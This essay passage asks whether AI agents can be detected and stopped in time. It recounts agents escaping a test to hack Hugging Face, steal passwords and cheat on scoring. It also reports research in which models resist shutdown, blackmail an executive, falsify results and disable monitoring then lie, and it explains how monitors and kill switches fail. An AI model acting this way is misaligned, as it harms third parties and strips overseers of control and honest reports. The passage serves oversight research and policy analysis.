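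The agents were supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered how to leave one another messages through a shared software service and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

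OpenAI published a timeline in its own technical report on the incident.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage; staff take the shared service offline and rebuild it |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt service |
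| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain confidential data from Hugging Face |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents copy private source code |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI picks up separate activity against its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI staff begin stopping the tests |
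| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and informs Hugging Face |

The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs finished on 12 July; OpenAI did not end it. METR could not find out why so many runs finished then. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert that started OpenAI's response came a little over eight days after the first theft of data. The first attempt to stop the tests came five and a half hours after that alert. In those hours, different agents read 956 stored passwords and keys on OpenAI's systems, including some belonging to the security tool that had raised the alarm. They also took full control of one of the underlying machines.

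More than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of the first message. If "a few" means four, their number doubled about every 43 minutes. At that rate, it would grow more than 200-fold during a delay of five and a half hours. The board never grew 200-fold from its first 50 members, because it could recruit only agents that OpenAI had already started. But an agent that could start others would not face that limit.

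Trying to steer such a group by checking on it once an hour would be roughly like trying to balance a three-inch stick. Stopping it is much more realistic, and OpenAI has set itself targets for that. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting worrying behaviour, and staff are then meant to check the alarm within another 30. In that hour, a group that doubles every 43 minutes grows less than threefold.

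Even a response within half an hour can be too late, however. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's stolen passwords on the message board 26 minutes after first getting hold of the company's data.

### Finding out and telling others

Almost all of the eight-day delay at OpenAI was in detection. Once staff realised on 20 July whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, they told the company the same day and the public the next. By then Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself and replaced some of the stolen passwords.

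Victims in other cases have waited longer to be told. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked it as spam and complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

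Each of these intervals combines the time the company took to detect the problem and the time it then took to report it. Until the company detects the problem, its agents can carry on. After that, the agents may have stopped, but until the company reports the problem, the victim doesn't know to change its passwords or check its records. Better monitoring shortens only the first delay. The second depends on lawyers, managers and legal requirements, and a company could shorten it now without new technology.

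The police tip also shows the limits of a quick response, because it was sent as soon as the agent submitted the form. An alarm even one second later would have been too late to stop it, though Anthropic could have apologised sooner. To prevent the tip, Anthropic would have needed a check before submission, like a broker's limit, or no connection to the site. It has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

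### Whether automatic monitors are fast enough

People who think we stay in control can reply that nobody needs to watch agents by hand, because one AI model can read another's output as quickly as it appears. OpenAI already offers customers a system in which a second model reviews an agent's riskier actions before the agent carries them out, so the check comes at the same point as a broker's limit. The system was not in use during the July tests, but OpenAI later ran it on some of the records and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

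OpenAI needed more than a faster response, though. On 27 June, staff investigated the alert and correctly traced it to agents in the hacking test, which were using the shared service to pass messages and reach other parts of the network, but decided that the test could continue. In May, an OpenAI team had already noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. Depending on which warning one counts, OpenAI detected the problem either eight days after the theft began or more than six weeks before it.

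People had plenty of time to act on those warnings but did not see how serious they were. Agents are supposed to hack in a hacking test, so an alarm triggered by hacking would sound constantly. An automatic monitor for AI agents has the same difficulty, because it has to determine whether an unfamiliar action is harmful and may have little evidence to use. The Chicago exchange, by contrast, could define a dangerous fall in price beforehand, and the X-29's computers only had to measure which way the nose was moving.

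The volume of material makes it harder to respond in time. Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's account, reported that the agents took 17,600 actions in the attack, most of which failed. That is about three a minute over four or five days. Someone who spent one minute on each action would need more than seven working weeks to read them all, and would have to spot the few that mattered.

METR's investigators could not read everything either, so they gave much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They estimate that this used about $400,000 worth of computing. According to a footnote in METR's report, quoted by a reader in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one of these assistants failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious or deceptive, though it was plainly both. The investigators relied mostly on GPT-5.6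 Sol, a model that had taken a small part in the attack. If a monitor and an agent share the same blind spot, they are like two identical flight computers with the same design error, and Stein's remedy would be to use a different kind of monitor.

A commenter in the same discussion worries that no single agent's record will reveal a harmful plan once agents divide the work. The records may also be wrong. In a summary of METR's investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that more than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained deliberately falsified results. All of these were small tests that were easy to notice, and agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Still, a monitor that relies on agents' own reports would be vulnerable if they did.

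False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. Suppose a company runs 50,000 agents a day and five of them do something dangerous. A monitor that catches all five and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would raise about 505 alarms a day, and about one in a hundred would be real. If each alarm took 30 minutes to check, the company would need more than 30 people checking them full-time.

The company could avoid most of that work by pausing every flagged agent automatically, but this would also interrupt 1 per cent of its harmless agents. That seems worthwhile inside a laboratory, and OpenAI is building a system to end tests if staff do not answer an alarm in time. Customers who depend on their agents may be less willing to accept the interruptions.

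The best way to deal with the difficulty of recognising harm is to use alarms that don't depend on recognising it. OpenAI's agents were not supposed to reach the internet, so an alarm on any outside connection could have sounded at six minutes past midnight on 8 July, three days before the theft, without anyone having to judge what the agents were doing. A broker's limit works the same way. OpenAI says it is adding such alarms, along with decoys that an honest agent would have no reason to touch. These measures suit agents with narrow permissions, but an agent that handles someone's e-mail and bank account needs to send messages and spend money, and no simple rule separates the payments its owner wants from those the owner would have refused.

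### Records and drills

Companies could do much to settle this by publishing five timestamps for each incident: when an agent first overstepped its instructions, when a monitor first flagged it, when a person first understood that it was serious, when the agent stopped, and when the victim found out. The gap between the first flag and a person's understanding would show whether monitors are failing to detect the problem or people are failing to act on it. In OpenAI's case, that gap was much longer than the time staff then took to begin stopping the tests.

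The companies would have to agree on when an incident begins, because the detection time depends on the start date. Fortune dates the start of the Hugging Face attack to 9 July and METR dates it to 11 July, while the agents first reached the internet on 8 July.

Published incidents would still make detection look faster than it is, because they leave out the ones that nobody has found. Companies could correct for this by planting harmless imitations of an escape in their normal work, without telling the people on duty, and timing the response. If they ran 60 such drills and stopped every one in time, they could be about 95 per cent confident of missing fewer than one in 20 similar cases. To show that they miss fewer than one in 1,000, they would need to stop about 3,000 in a row, which is feasible only if software runs most of the drills.

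Outsiders should choose some of the drills, since a company's own staff tend to test for escapes they have already thought of. METR would be an obvious candidate, but Greenblatt notes that its August investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards. As a result, nobody outside the company has tested OpenAI's claim that its new monitoring would have caught the agents in time.

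## Does the stopping mechanism work against the process it must stop?

OpenAI's staff received an alert about their agents on 27 June 2026, two weeks before the theft from Hugging Face. Even if they had understood it at once, they would still have needed a kill mechanism, which is a device or procedure for stopping a process immediately. Engineers usually test such mechanisms while the process is running normally, but conditions in an emergency can be very different.

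A stop may not work even if somebody uses it in time, contrary to what the argument from ownership assumes. The process can wreck the stopping mechanism, as an oil well did in 2010. It can also remain dangerous after it stops, as three reactors did in 2011. If the process includes people, they can react to a stop they know is coming, as Chinese investors may have done in 2016.

### The bent pipe at Deepwater Horizon

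On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico to the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded, killing 11 people. A blowout preventer, a tall stack of valves for sealing the well, sat on the seabed. Its last resort was the blind shear ram, a pair of blades meant to cut through the drill pipe and close the hole.

Investigators later found the pipe bent inside the preventer. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded in 2014 that the pipe had probably buckled within the first few minutes of the blowout, though most investigators had assumed it bent later. The crew had closed the parts of the preventer that seal the space around the pipe. Pressure inside the pipe then rose far above the pressure outside, and the difference bent it.

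The preventer's blades probably closed that night, after the explosions had cut its connections to the rig and triggered an automatic backup. The blades could cut a straight pipe in the middle of the opening, but this pipe had bowed to the side. They punctured it instead of cutting through it, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

The simple model treats the ability to stop a process as fixed. At Macondo, that ability fell as the emergency grew, because the pressure that made the blowout preventer's blades necessary also moved the pipe out of their reach. Chernobyl's shutdown rods had a similar weakness, since they sped up the reaction in the state the crew had put the reactor in.

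The Board also found that the backup had worked by luck. Two control units could each trigger the blades. In one, faulty wiring had drained a battery and disabled the unit. In the other, a wiring mistake meant that a valve's two electric coils would pull against each other. But a battery there was also flat, so only one coil came on and the valve opened. Routine tests had revealed none of these faults.

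### Fukushima's reactors after shutdown

When an earthquake struck Japan on 11 March 2011, the three reactors then running at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down automatically. The control rods went in and stopped the chain reactions within seconds, so as a shutdown mechanism they worked as designed.

The fragments of split uranium atoms are radioactive, though, and they give off heat as they decay. No control rod affects this. A common approximation for the heat, as a share of the reactor's full power, is

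P/P₀ = 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + t₀)^(−0.2)]

where *t* is the number of seconds since shutdown and *t₀* is the number of seconds the reactor had been running. Unit 1, the smallest of the three, produced 1,380 megawatts of heat at full power. If it had been running for a year, the formula gives the following.

| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat | Boiling water it turns to steam |
|---|---|---|---|
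| 1 hour | 1.1% | 15 MW | 24 tonnes an hour |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 6.5 MW | 10 tonnes an hour |
| 1 week | 0.25% | 3.5 MW | 6 tonnes an hour |
| 1 month | 0.14% | 1.9 MW | 3 tonnes an hour |

Somebody has to keep replacing the water for weeks. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and diesel generators took over. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded most of them and many of the batteries.

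Unit 1 had a cooling system that needed no pumps. Steam rose into tubes in a tank of cold water, condensed and ran back into the reactor. Its designers had set the valves to close if the control circuit lost power, in case a broken pipe was leaking radioactive steam. When the flood cut the power, the circuit sent the signal to close, according to the Japanese government's investigation committee. Closing the valves would have been safe if a pipe had burst, but with no other cooling available, it shut off one of the few systems that could have protected the core.

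The cores of all three reactors melted over the next few days, hydrogen explosions wrecked several of the buildings, and more than 100,000 people left their homes.

A stopped process is in a safe state if it does no further harm when left unattended. Stopping an AI agent may not achieve this, because the agent may already have given out passwords, placed orders, started other programs or left a database half converted. Similarly, when Knight Capital's faulty program stopped, the firm still owned billions of dollars of shares it did not want. Stopping an agent can also cause harm if a hospital or power company relies on it and has no replacement.

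### China's trading halts

China's stock exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers on 1 January 2016. If the CSI 300 index of large companies fell by 5 per cent in a day, trading would stop for 15 minutes. If it fell by 7 per cent, trading would stop until the next day.

On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell to the 5 per cent limit shortly after lunch. When trading resumed, the loss reached 7 per cent in about seven minutes. On 7 January the index fell 5 per cent in about 13 minutes and, after the pause, took about two more minutes to reach a 7 per cent loss. The regulator suspended the system that evening, after four trading days.

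One explanation is that the halts helped cause the fall they were meant to prevent, which economists call a magnet effect. An investor who expects trading to stop when the market is down 7% has a reason to sell when it is down 5%, since he may be unable to sell later. If many investors reason this way, the market falls faster as it approaches the limit. The regulator's spokesman acknowledged some magnet effect but denied that the circuit breakers were the main cause of the fall.

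The speed of the falls fits this explanation. On 4 January, the last two percentage points came roughly seven times as fast as the first five, and on 7 January two or three times as fast. But sell orders also build up during a pause for ordinary reasons, and would cause a burst of selling even if nobody feared the next halt.

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a model in which fully rational investors produce a magnet effect. As prices near the limit, they swing more, and the market becomes more likely to reach the limit than it would be without a circuit breaker. In *Trading Strategies during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements*, Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004) found that traders in New York hurried their trades ahead of a halt in October 1997.

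However, investors had plenty of other reasons to sell. A survey of Chinese manufacturers had come out weak, the central bank was letting the currency fall, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The index still fell by about 5 per cent on 11 January, after the circuit breakers had been removed. American markets halted four times in March 2020 after falls of 7 per cent, and an industry working group that studied those days found no sign of a magnet effect.

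The American and Chinese results may both be right. The second American limit was a fall of 13 per cent, six points beyond the first, and the market never reached it. China's second limit was only two points beyond its first, so an investor returning from the first pause had good reason to expect another halt. That second halt also kept him from trading for the rest of the day. In Chicago in 2010, the pause lasted only five seconds, so traders had little reason to rush to trade before it.

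The evidence supports a magnet effect in China as a contributing, though probably secondary, cause. It also shows that a stop can change the behaviour of the people it applies to before anyone uses it.

### Why anticipation matters most for agents

Unlike an oil well, which has no information about its blowout preventer, an AI agent may read about its own kill mechanism in its instructions, the code it is working on or the text it learned from. When members of Congress proposed a kill-switch law in July 2026, Semafor noted that their task could be tricky because capable models have information that people might switch them off. They can copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives or disable the switch, and researchers have caught models attempting all three.

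Anticipation matters more than the other two failures because it can cause both. An agent that expects to be stopped can deliberately weaken the stopping mechanism beforehand, whereas the well damaged its blowout preventer by accident. The agent can also arrange for work to continue after it has stopped, leaving its owners with a process they still have to control, as Fukushima's operators had to manage decay heat after the reactors shut down.

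An agent need not fear death to resist being stopped. Suppose it scores 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise, and there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will stop it first. If it leaves the stopping mechanism alone, it scores 0.7 on average. If it can block the mechanism without a penalty, it scores 1. Training that rewards finished tasks will therefore favour blocking unless it also penalises blocking.

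Whether an agent learns to resist being stopped depends partly on how it is trained, however. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) showed that some standard learning methods do not teach an agent to avoid interruptions, and that designers can modify others to prevent them from doing so. This result concerns agents that learn from being interrupted, and an agent that already knows about the switch and can plan around it is harder to deal with.

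So far, most failures to stop agents have had simpler causes than agents anticipating the stop. Nobody at OpenAI tried to stop the tests until 19 July 2026, so until then the agents had nothing to resist. Better alarms would have helped more than a better off switch. But alarms will improve and agents will get better at planning, so agents' anticipation of being stopped is likely to matter more over time.

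### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) asked when an agent would have an incentive to let people switch it off. In their model, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a human, but is unsure of *U*. (Here *U* is utility, not control authority.) The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait. The human knows *U* and lets the robot act only if *U* is positive.

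Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of *U* over everything the robot thinks possible. Switching off is worth 0. Deferring to the human is worth E[max(U,0)], because the human allows the good actions and replaces the bad ones with 0. Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(U,0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0. The same is therefore true of the averages:

E[max(U,0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

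The robot never loses by deferring, and it gains whenever the human might change the outcome for the better.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4. Deferring to the human has an expected value of 8, because the human stops the action when it would lose 20.

People make mistakes, so suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. The robot then gets 8(1 − *e*) from the good cases and loses 4*e* in the bad ones, so deferring yields 8 − 12*e*. This falls to 4 when *e* is 1/3, so the robot does better by ignoring a human who is wrong more than a third of the time.

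That leaves a lot of room for human error, but the room shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring, if the human is always right | Human error rate at which the advantage disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An agent that is certain about what it wants gains nothing by deferring to people, so the slightest drawback or human error is enough to make it act alone. This is a serious objection, because an agent that maximises a fixed score is certain from the start. Even an agent designed to be unsure becomes less so as it learns what people like.

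The robot's certainty may also be wrong, and the robot then has the least incentive to defer in some of the cases where people most need it to. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) showed that if designers make a mistake in the robot's initial beliefs or in the values it is supposed to learn, the robot may override a human who is right.

The game also assumes that the human supervisor can see everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption and found that a robot may avoid the switch even when its supervisor is perfectly rational and the two want the same things. If the robot knows something the supervisor doesn't, she may block an action that she would have approved with the same information. Agents that read thousands of files for a busy employer often know things the employer doesn't.

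I think the game is most useful as an explanation of why uncertainty makes an agent easier to stop.

 It gives designers no method for keeping the uncertainty in place.

### Agents that are indifferent to shutdown

Other researchers have tried to make an agent indifferent to the switch, however confident it is. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues examined a proposal to compensate the agent for being stopped. If finishing a task is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 0, designers add 10 to the value of shutdown. The agent then has no reason to give up even a little value to block the switch. But it also has no reason to do so to repair a broken switch, or to make sure any programs it creates have one.

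Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent would prefer earning its owner more money in an hour to earning less, but would have no preference between working for one hour and working for two. It should therefore be unwilling to give anything up to change how long it runs, and resisting shutdown nearly always requires some sacrifice.

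Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tried this on very simple agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. The agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and each grid had a button that delayed shutdown. Each agent played the same grid many times and earned less for its coins whenever it repeated a run length. The agents learned to choose short and long runs about equally often, and to collect coins efficiently in both. Agents with an ordinary reward nearly always chose whichever run length offered more coins.

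This demonstrates that training can produce indifference, but a grid of coins is a much simpler setting than the one faced by an agent that runs a company's software. The maintenance problem also remains, since an indifferent agent has no motive of its own to keep the switch working. Owners can give that job to someone else, as they would with a fire alarm.

### Experiments with shutdown

In May 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported an experiment in which models worked on a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that the computer would shut down before they could finish. Palisade ran each model 100 times with an instruction to allow the shutdown and 100 times without it.

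| Model | Prevented shutdown, told to allow it | Prevented shutdown, not told |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 7 of 100 | 79 of 100 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 100 | 3 of 100 |

A one-sentence instruction made a large difference to o3's behaviour, far more than chance could explain. Another OpenAI model, codex-mini, prevented the shutdown in 12 of 100 runs despite the instruction. The gap between o3's 7 and codex-mini's 12 could easily be chance. A result of 0 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.

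*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 later trials that Palisade's researchers ran with thirteen models. The models differed greatly, and in the worst case one interfered with the shutdown 97 per cent of the time despite being instructed not to. Developers put their most important rules in the system prompt, the instructions they give a model before any user's request, but the models were less likely to obey the instruction not to interfere when it was placed there.

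In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, questioned what such results mean. The models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that made finishing impossible. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda made clear that allowing the shutdown came first, the models they tested stopped interfering. On this reading, the models were trying to finish a task under confusing instructions and had no particular wish to survive.

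Palisade replied that clearer wording reduced the resistance, but some models still resisted. It also found that some models interfered more often when told they would never run again. This looks like self-preservation, but it does not settle the dispute, because a model that never runs again also cannot finish the problems.

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of 16 models in a fictional company, separated the two motives somewhat better. In one scenario, a model was given information that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. When the model's assigned goal also conflicted with the company's new direction, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 of 100 runs. Several models still blackmailed him when they faced replacement without any conflict over goals. Those cases are harder to explain as pursuit of an assigned goal, though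 the scenario left the models few other options, and they may have responded as if continuing a story with an obvious next step.

A cleaner experiment would separate stopping the task from shutting down the model. In one version, the shutdown would come after the model had finished the task. In another, a different program would stop the task while the model kept running. Interference in the first version would suggest self-preservation, while interference only in the second would suggest that the model was trying to finish the task.

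If a system resists shutdown because it is confused, better instructions can fix the problem, but they are unlikely to fix a settled aim. The cause matters less to someone whose attempt to stop the system has just failed. In Palisade's *Shutdown Resistance on Robots* (2026), the model Grok 4 controlled a robot dog patrolling a room, and a person could press a red button to shut it down. The model prevented the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and in 52 of 100 simulated trials.

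Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the behaviour has not disappeared. On 20 October 2026 OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. The company said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026).

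These two cases happened in OpenAI's own work rather than in an artificial puzzle. They are too few to establish a rate, and they involved monitoring, which is separate from the shutdown mechanism. But staff use monitoring to decide when to stop an agent, so an agent that weakens it, for whatever reason, lengthens the response time even if the switch still works.

### Proposals for a legal kill switch

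On 18 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend whether the law should require a kill switch for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation continually checking that it works. The order did not require anybody to build a kill switch, although news reports called it a kill-switch order. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, points out that a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 had included the same idea.

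Jason Goldman, one of four experts who advised on the work, said the executive order raised the question of "whether a model can be reliably shut down", quoted in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). The recommendations, released on 18 November, would require companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state could use this power when a company refused to act, and that companies would have to report a critical incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days. All of this needs legislation,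 and new bills can't come before 7 December.

U.S. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. The bill covers AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and earn the companies selling access to them at least $500 million a year. Those companies would have to be able to stop a model running, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after an incident, and disobeying would carry a penalty of up to $20 million a day. A company could appeal, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

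The draft deals sensibly with several of the failures described above. It counts interference with a lawful shutdown instruction as an incident in its own right, and does the same when a system hides its actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The Secretary would consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down or switching to an earlier version, and the risk to critical infrastructure. After a shutdown, the company would have to preserve the model and its records, and the department would check that the shutdown had happened.

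The draft also has a gap, because an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in at Hugging Face began in a structured test. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents got out, but the draft does not say so, and a company under pressure would have every reason to argue that the test was still running.

Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September, saying people must remain in control of complex AI systems. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, also lists the Stop Rogue AI Act of 15 September, which would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for controlling agents. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cite Senate bill 5417 as a further proposal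 to require kill switches. They note that some of these proposals would also let officials order a shutdown.

### Where a switch could act

Feldgoise and colleagues explain that "kill switch" can refer to many mechanisms, from cutting the power to a chip to blocking an internet address. Each works at a particular level and has an owner, who may not be the company that developed the AI. At every level, the action can be narrow or broad. For example, an operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. The broader action stops more of the danger but also interrupts more of other people's work.

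The right choice depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, its developer can block his account. If an agent has escaped without its developer noticing, stopping it may take several broad measures by different owners. Before giving an order, officials would need to know the incident's source, which action would stop it with the least disruption, who can take that action and how to confirm that it worked. In the July incident, OpenAI could not have identified the source until the 20th.

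*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) ranks the options for stopping a rogue AI from mildest to most drastic and explains why each might fail.

| Step | Who would take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or the firm using the model | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud provider | It has passwords or accounts nobody knows about |
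| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
| Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or has lost control of its systems |
| Force a network disconnection | Internet and network companies | Many firms must act, and one missed connection is enough |
| Cut the electricity | Utility or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI is using computers abroad |

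The last step is what people usually mean by pulling the plug. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do it quickly. Data centres also have backup power to keep them running if the grid fails, and in two recent events it did so after they lost their grid connection. As with the valves at Fukushima, a safeguard against one danger makes it harder to deal with another.

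The six steps may share a cause of failure, as the safeguards at Bhopal did. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI could cause several failures at once by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown or feeding them false records.

The argument from ownership is still a good one in ordinary cases. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", because someone can unplug a cable. He thinks local action could have been enough for the incidents so far, but that a worldwide cutoff would be almost impossible. Copies that spread to other people's computers are a separate difficulty, as are the genetic kill switches that biologists build into living things.

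Mark Nitzberg, of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that designers could reverse the signal, so that every chip in a data centre would stop unless it received a message from the authorities each minute. Such a switch works even when nobody can reach the chip, so an agent cannot defeat it just by blocking messages.

False stops would be the main drawback. If one message in a million failed to arrive, a single chip would stop about once every two years, but a data centre with 100,000 chips would have about 144 stops a day. Designers could make each chip stop only after a third missed message, which would nearly eliminate random stops but delay the response by a couple of minutes. If the transmitter failed, every chip would still stop at once, so hospitals and other users would need a backup.

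Vermeer doubts that companies would promptly use even a perfect switch, because a shutdown costs them money and may help their competitors. Clear rules made in advance would help, as they do for brokers. A stop that causes little disruption would also help, because staff are more willing to pause an agent for ten minutes when they know they can resume its work.

### How to test a stop

The faults in Deepwater Horizon's controls were hidden because nothing reveals a broken emergency device until somebody tries it. Safety engineers have a simple estimate for this. If hidden faults appear at a rate of λ per year and a test every *I* years finds and fixes them, the chance that the device is broken when needed is about

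λI/2

If a switch develops one hidden fault every five years on average, testing it yearly leaves about a 10 per cent chance that it will fail when needed. Monthly testing reduces that chance to about 0.8 per cent, and weekly testing to about 0.2 per cent. Software changes more often than a blowout preventer, so companies should also test whenever they change the agent, its permissions or the switch.

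The formula counts only faults that the test can find. Repeated tests on straight pipe would not have shown what the blades would do to a bent one. A company should therefore test stopping its agents under the worst conditions it can safely create: at full scale, with some of its monitoring broken, and when the agents have almost finished a task they were strongly instructed to complete.

After a shutdown, testers should check that the system is in a safe state. They could wait a day and look for programs still running, passwords that still work and orders nobody cancelled. They should also measure how long customers need to switch to something else, and check whether the company can restart the work without losing it.

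To test the effect of anticipation, testers could stop agents without warning in half the trials and announce the stop in the other half. If agents rush to finish work, hide files or interfere more often when warned, the stop has a magnet effect. Agents may recognise the test, so some trials should take place during normal work.

A company should not rely on its agents' cooperation in any case. In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2024) propose testing safeguards against a model that is deliberately trying to defeat them. To test a kill mechanism this way, the company would instruct a capable agent inside a sealed network to prevent its own shutdown. If the mechanism still stopped the agent, the dispute over self-preservation would matter much less, because the mechanism would work even if the agent resisted. The result would hold only for agents no more capable than the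 one tested, so the company would have to repeat the test for each new model.

Outsiders need to run some of these tests, and the California proposals would require independent checks. According to Lost Coast Outpost, Rif Saurous of METR told state senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. Newsom's experts suggest that the state consider assigning the auditors itself, so that a company could not choose who tries to break its switch.

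## Can a process that copies itself be recalled?

Even an off switch that passes every test stops only the copies it can reach. Once a process has copied itself onto other people's computers, or into wild animals, its owner can no longer shut it down from one place. Any surviving copy can also restart the spread, so stopping nearly all of them may only delay it.

### How much of the spread to block

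Suppose each copy makes *R* more, on average, before it disappears. *R* is the multiplication factor from the earlier examples. If defenders block a fraction *f* of the attempts at copying, each copy makes only R(1 − f) more. The spread dies out if that number is below 1, which requires

f > 1 − 1/R

Defenders have to block more than two-thirds of the attempts when *R* is 3, and more than 90 per cent when it is 10.

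Blocking only slightly more than the minimum produces a slow decline. If there are 10,000 copies and the defenders reduce *R* to 0.9, it takes about 87 rounds of copying to get down to a single copy. If they reduce it to 0.5, it takes about 13. They have to keep the blocks in place the whole time.

Deleting copies without blocking new ones achieves much less. If defenders delete 99.9 per cent of 10,000 copies, ten remain, and with *R* at 3 there are more than 10,000 again within seven rounds. Even if only one copy remains, the chance that its line dies out is only about 6 per cent, assuming the number of copies each one makes varies randomly around 3.

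*R* also depends on how long copies last. A copy that makes *b* new copies a day and lasts *L* days makes *bL* in all, so finding copies in half the time reduces *R* as much as blocking half the copying attempts.

### The worm at Xerox PARC

Around 1980, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) wrote programs called worms to do useful work on about 100 computers that stood idle at night. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes how each worm's parts ran on separate computers and regularly reported to one another. If one part stopped reporting, the others found an idle computer and loaded a replacement. This negative feedback was meant to keep the number of parts in each worm constant.

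Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight and found dozens of computers crashed the next morning. When they restarted one, the worm loaded itself again and the computer promptly crashed. They suspected that a copy had become corrupted on its way between machines, so that it crashed every computer it started on. Each crash left the worm one part short, so it searched for another idle computer. The mechanism meant to keep the worm at a constant size was now spreading it through the building, and some of the computers were behind locked doors.

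The researchers had worried vaguely about something like this, so they had written a separate program that could send a stop command over the network. The command stopped every worm, but about 100 computers were still down.

The message worked because every running copy could receive it and still had the code to act on it. If the corruption had damaged that code instead, the researchers would have had to find the copies one by one. They had also left out any code for writing to the computers' disks, so even a worm that did not act on the message could not have destroyed anyone's files.

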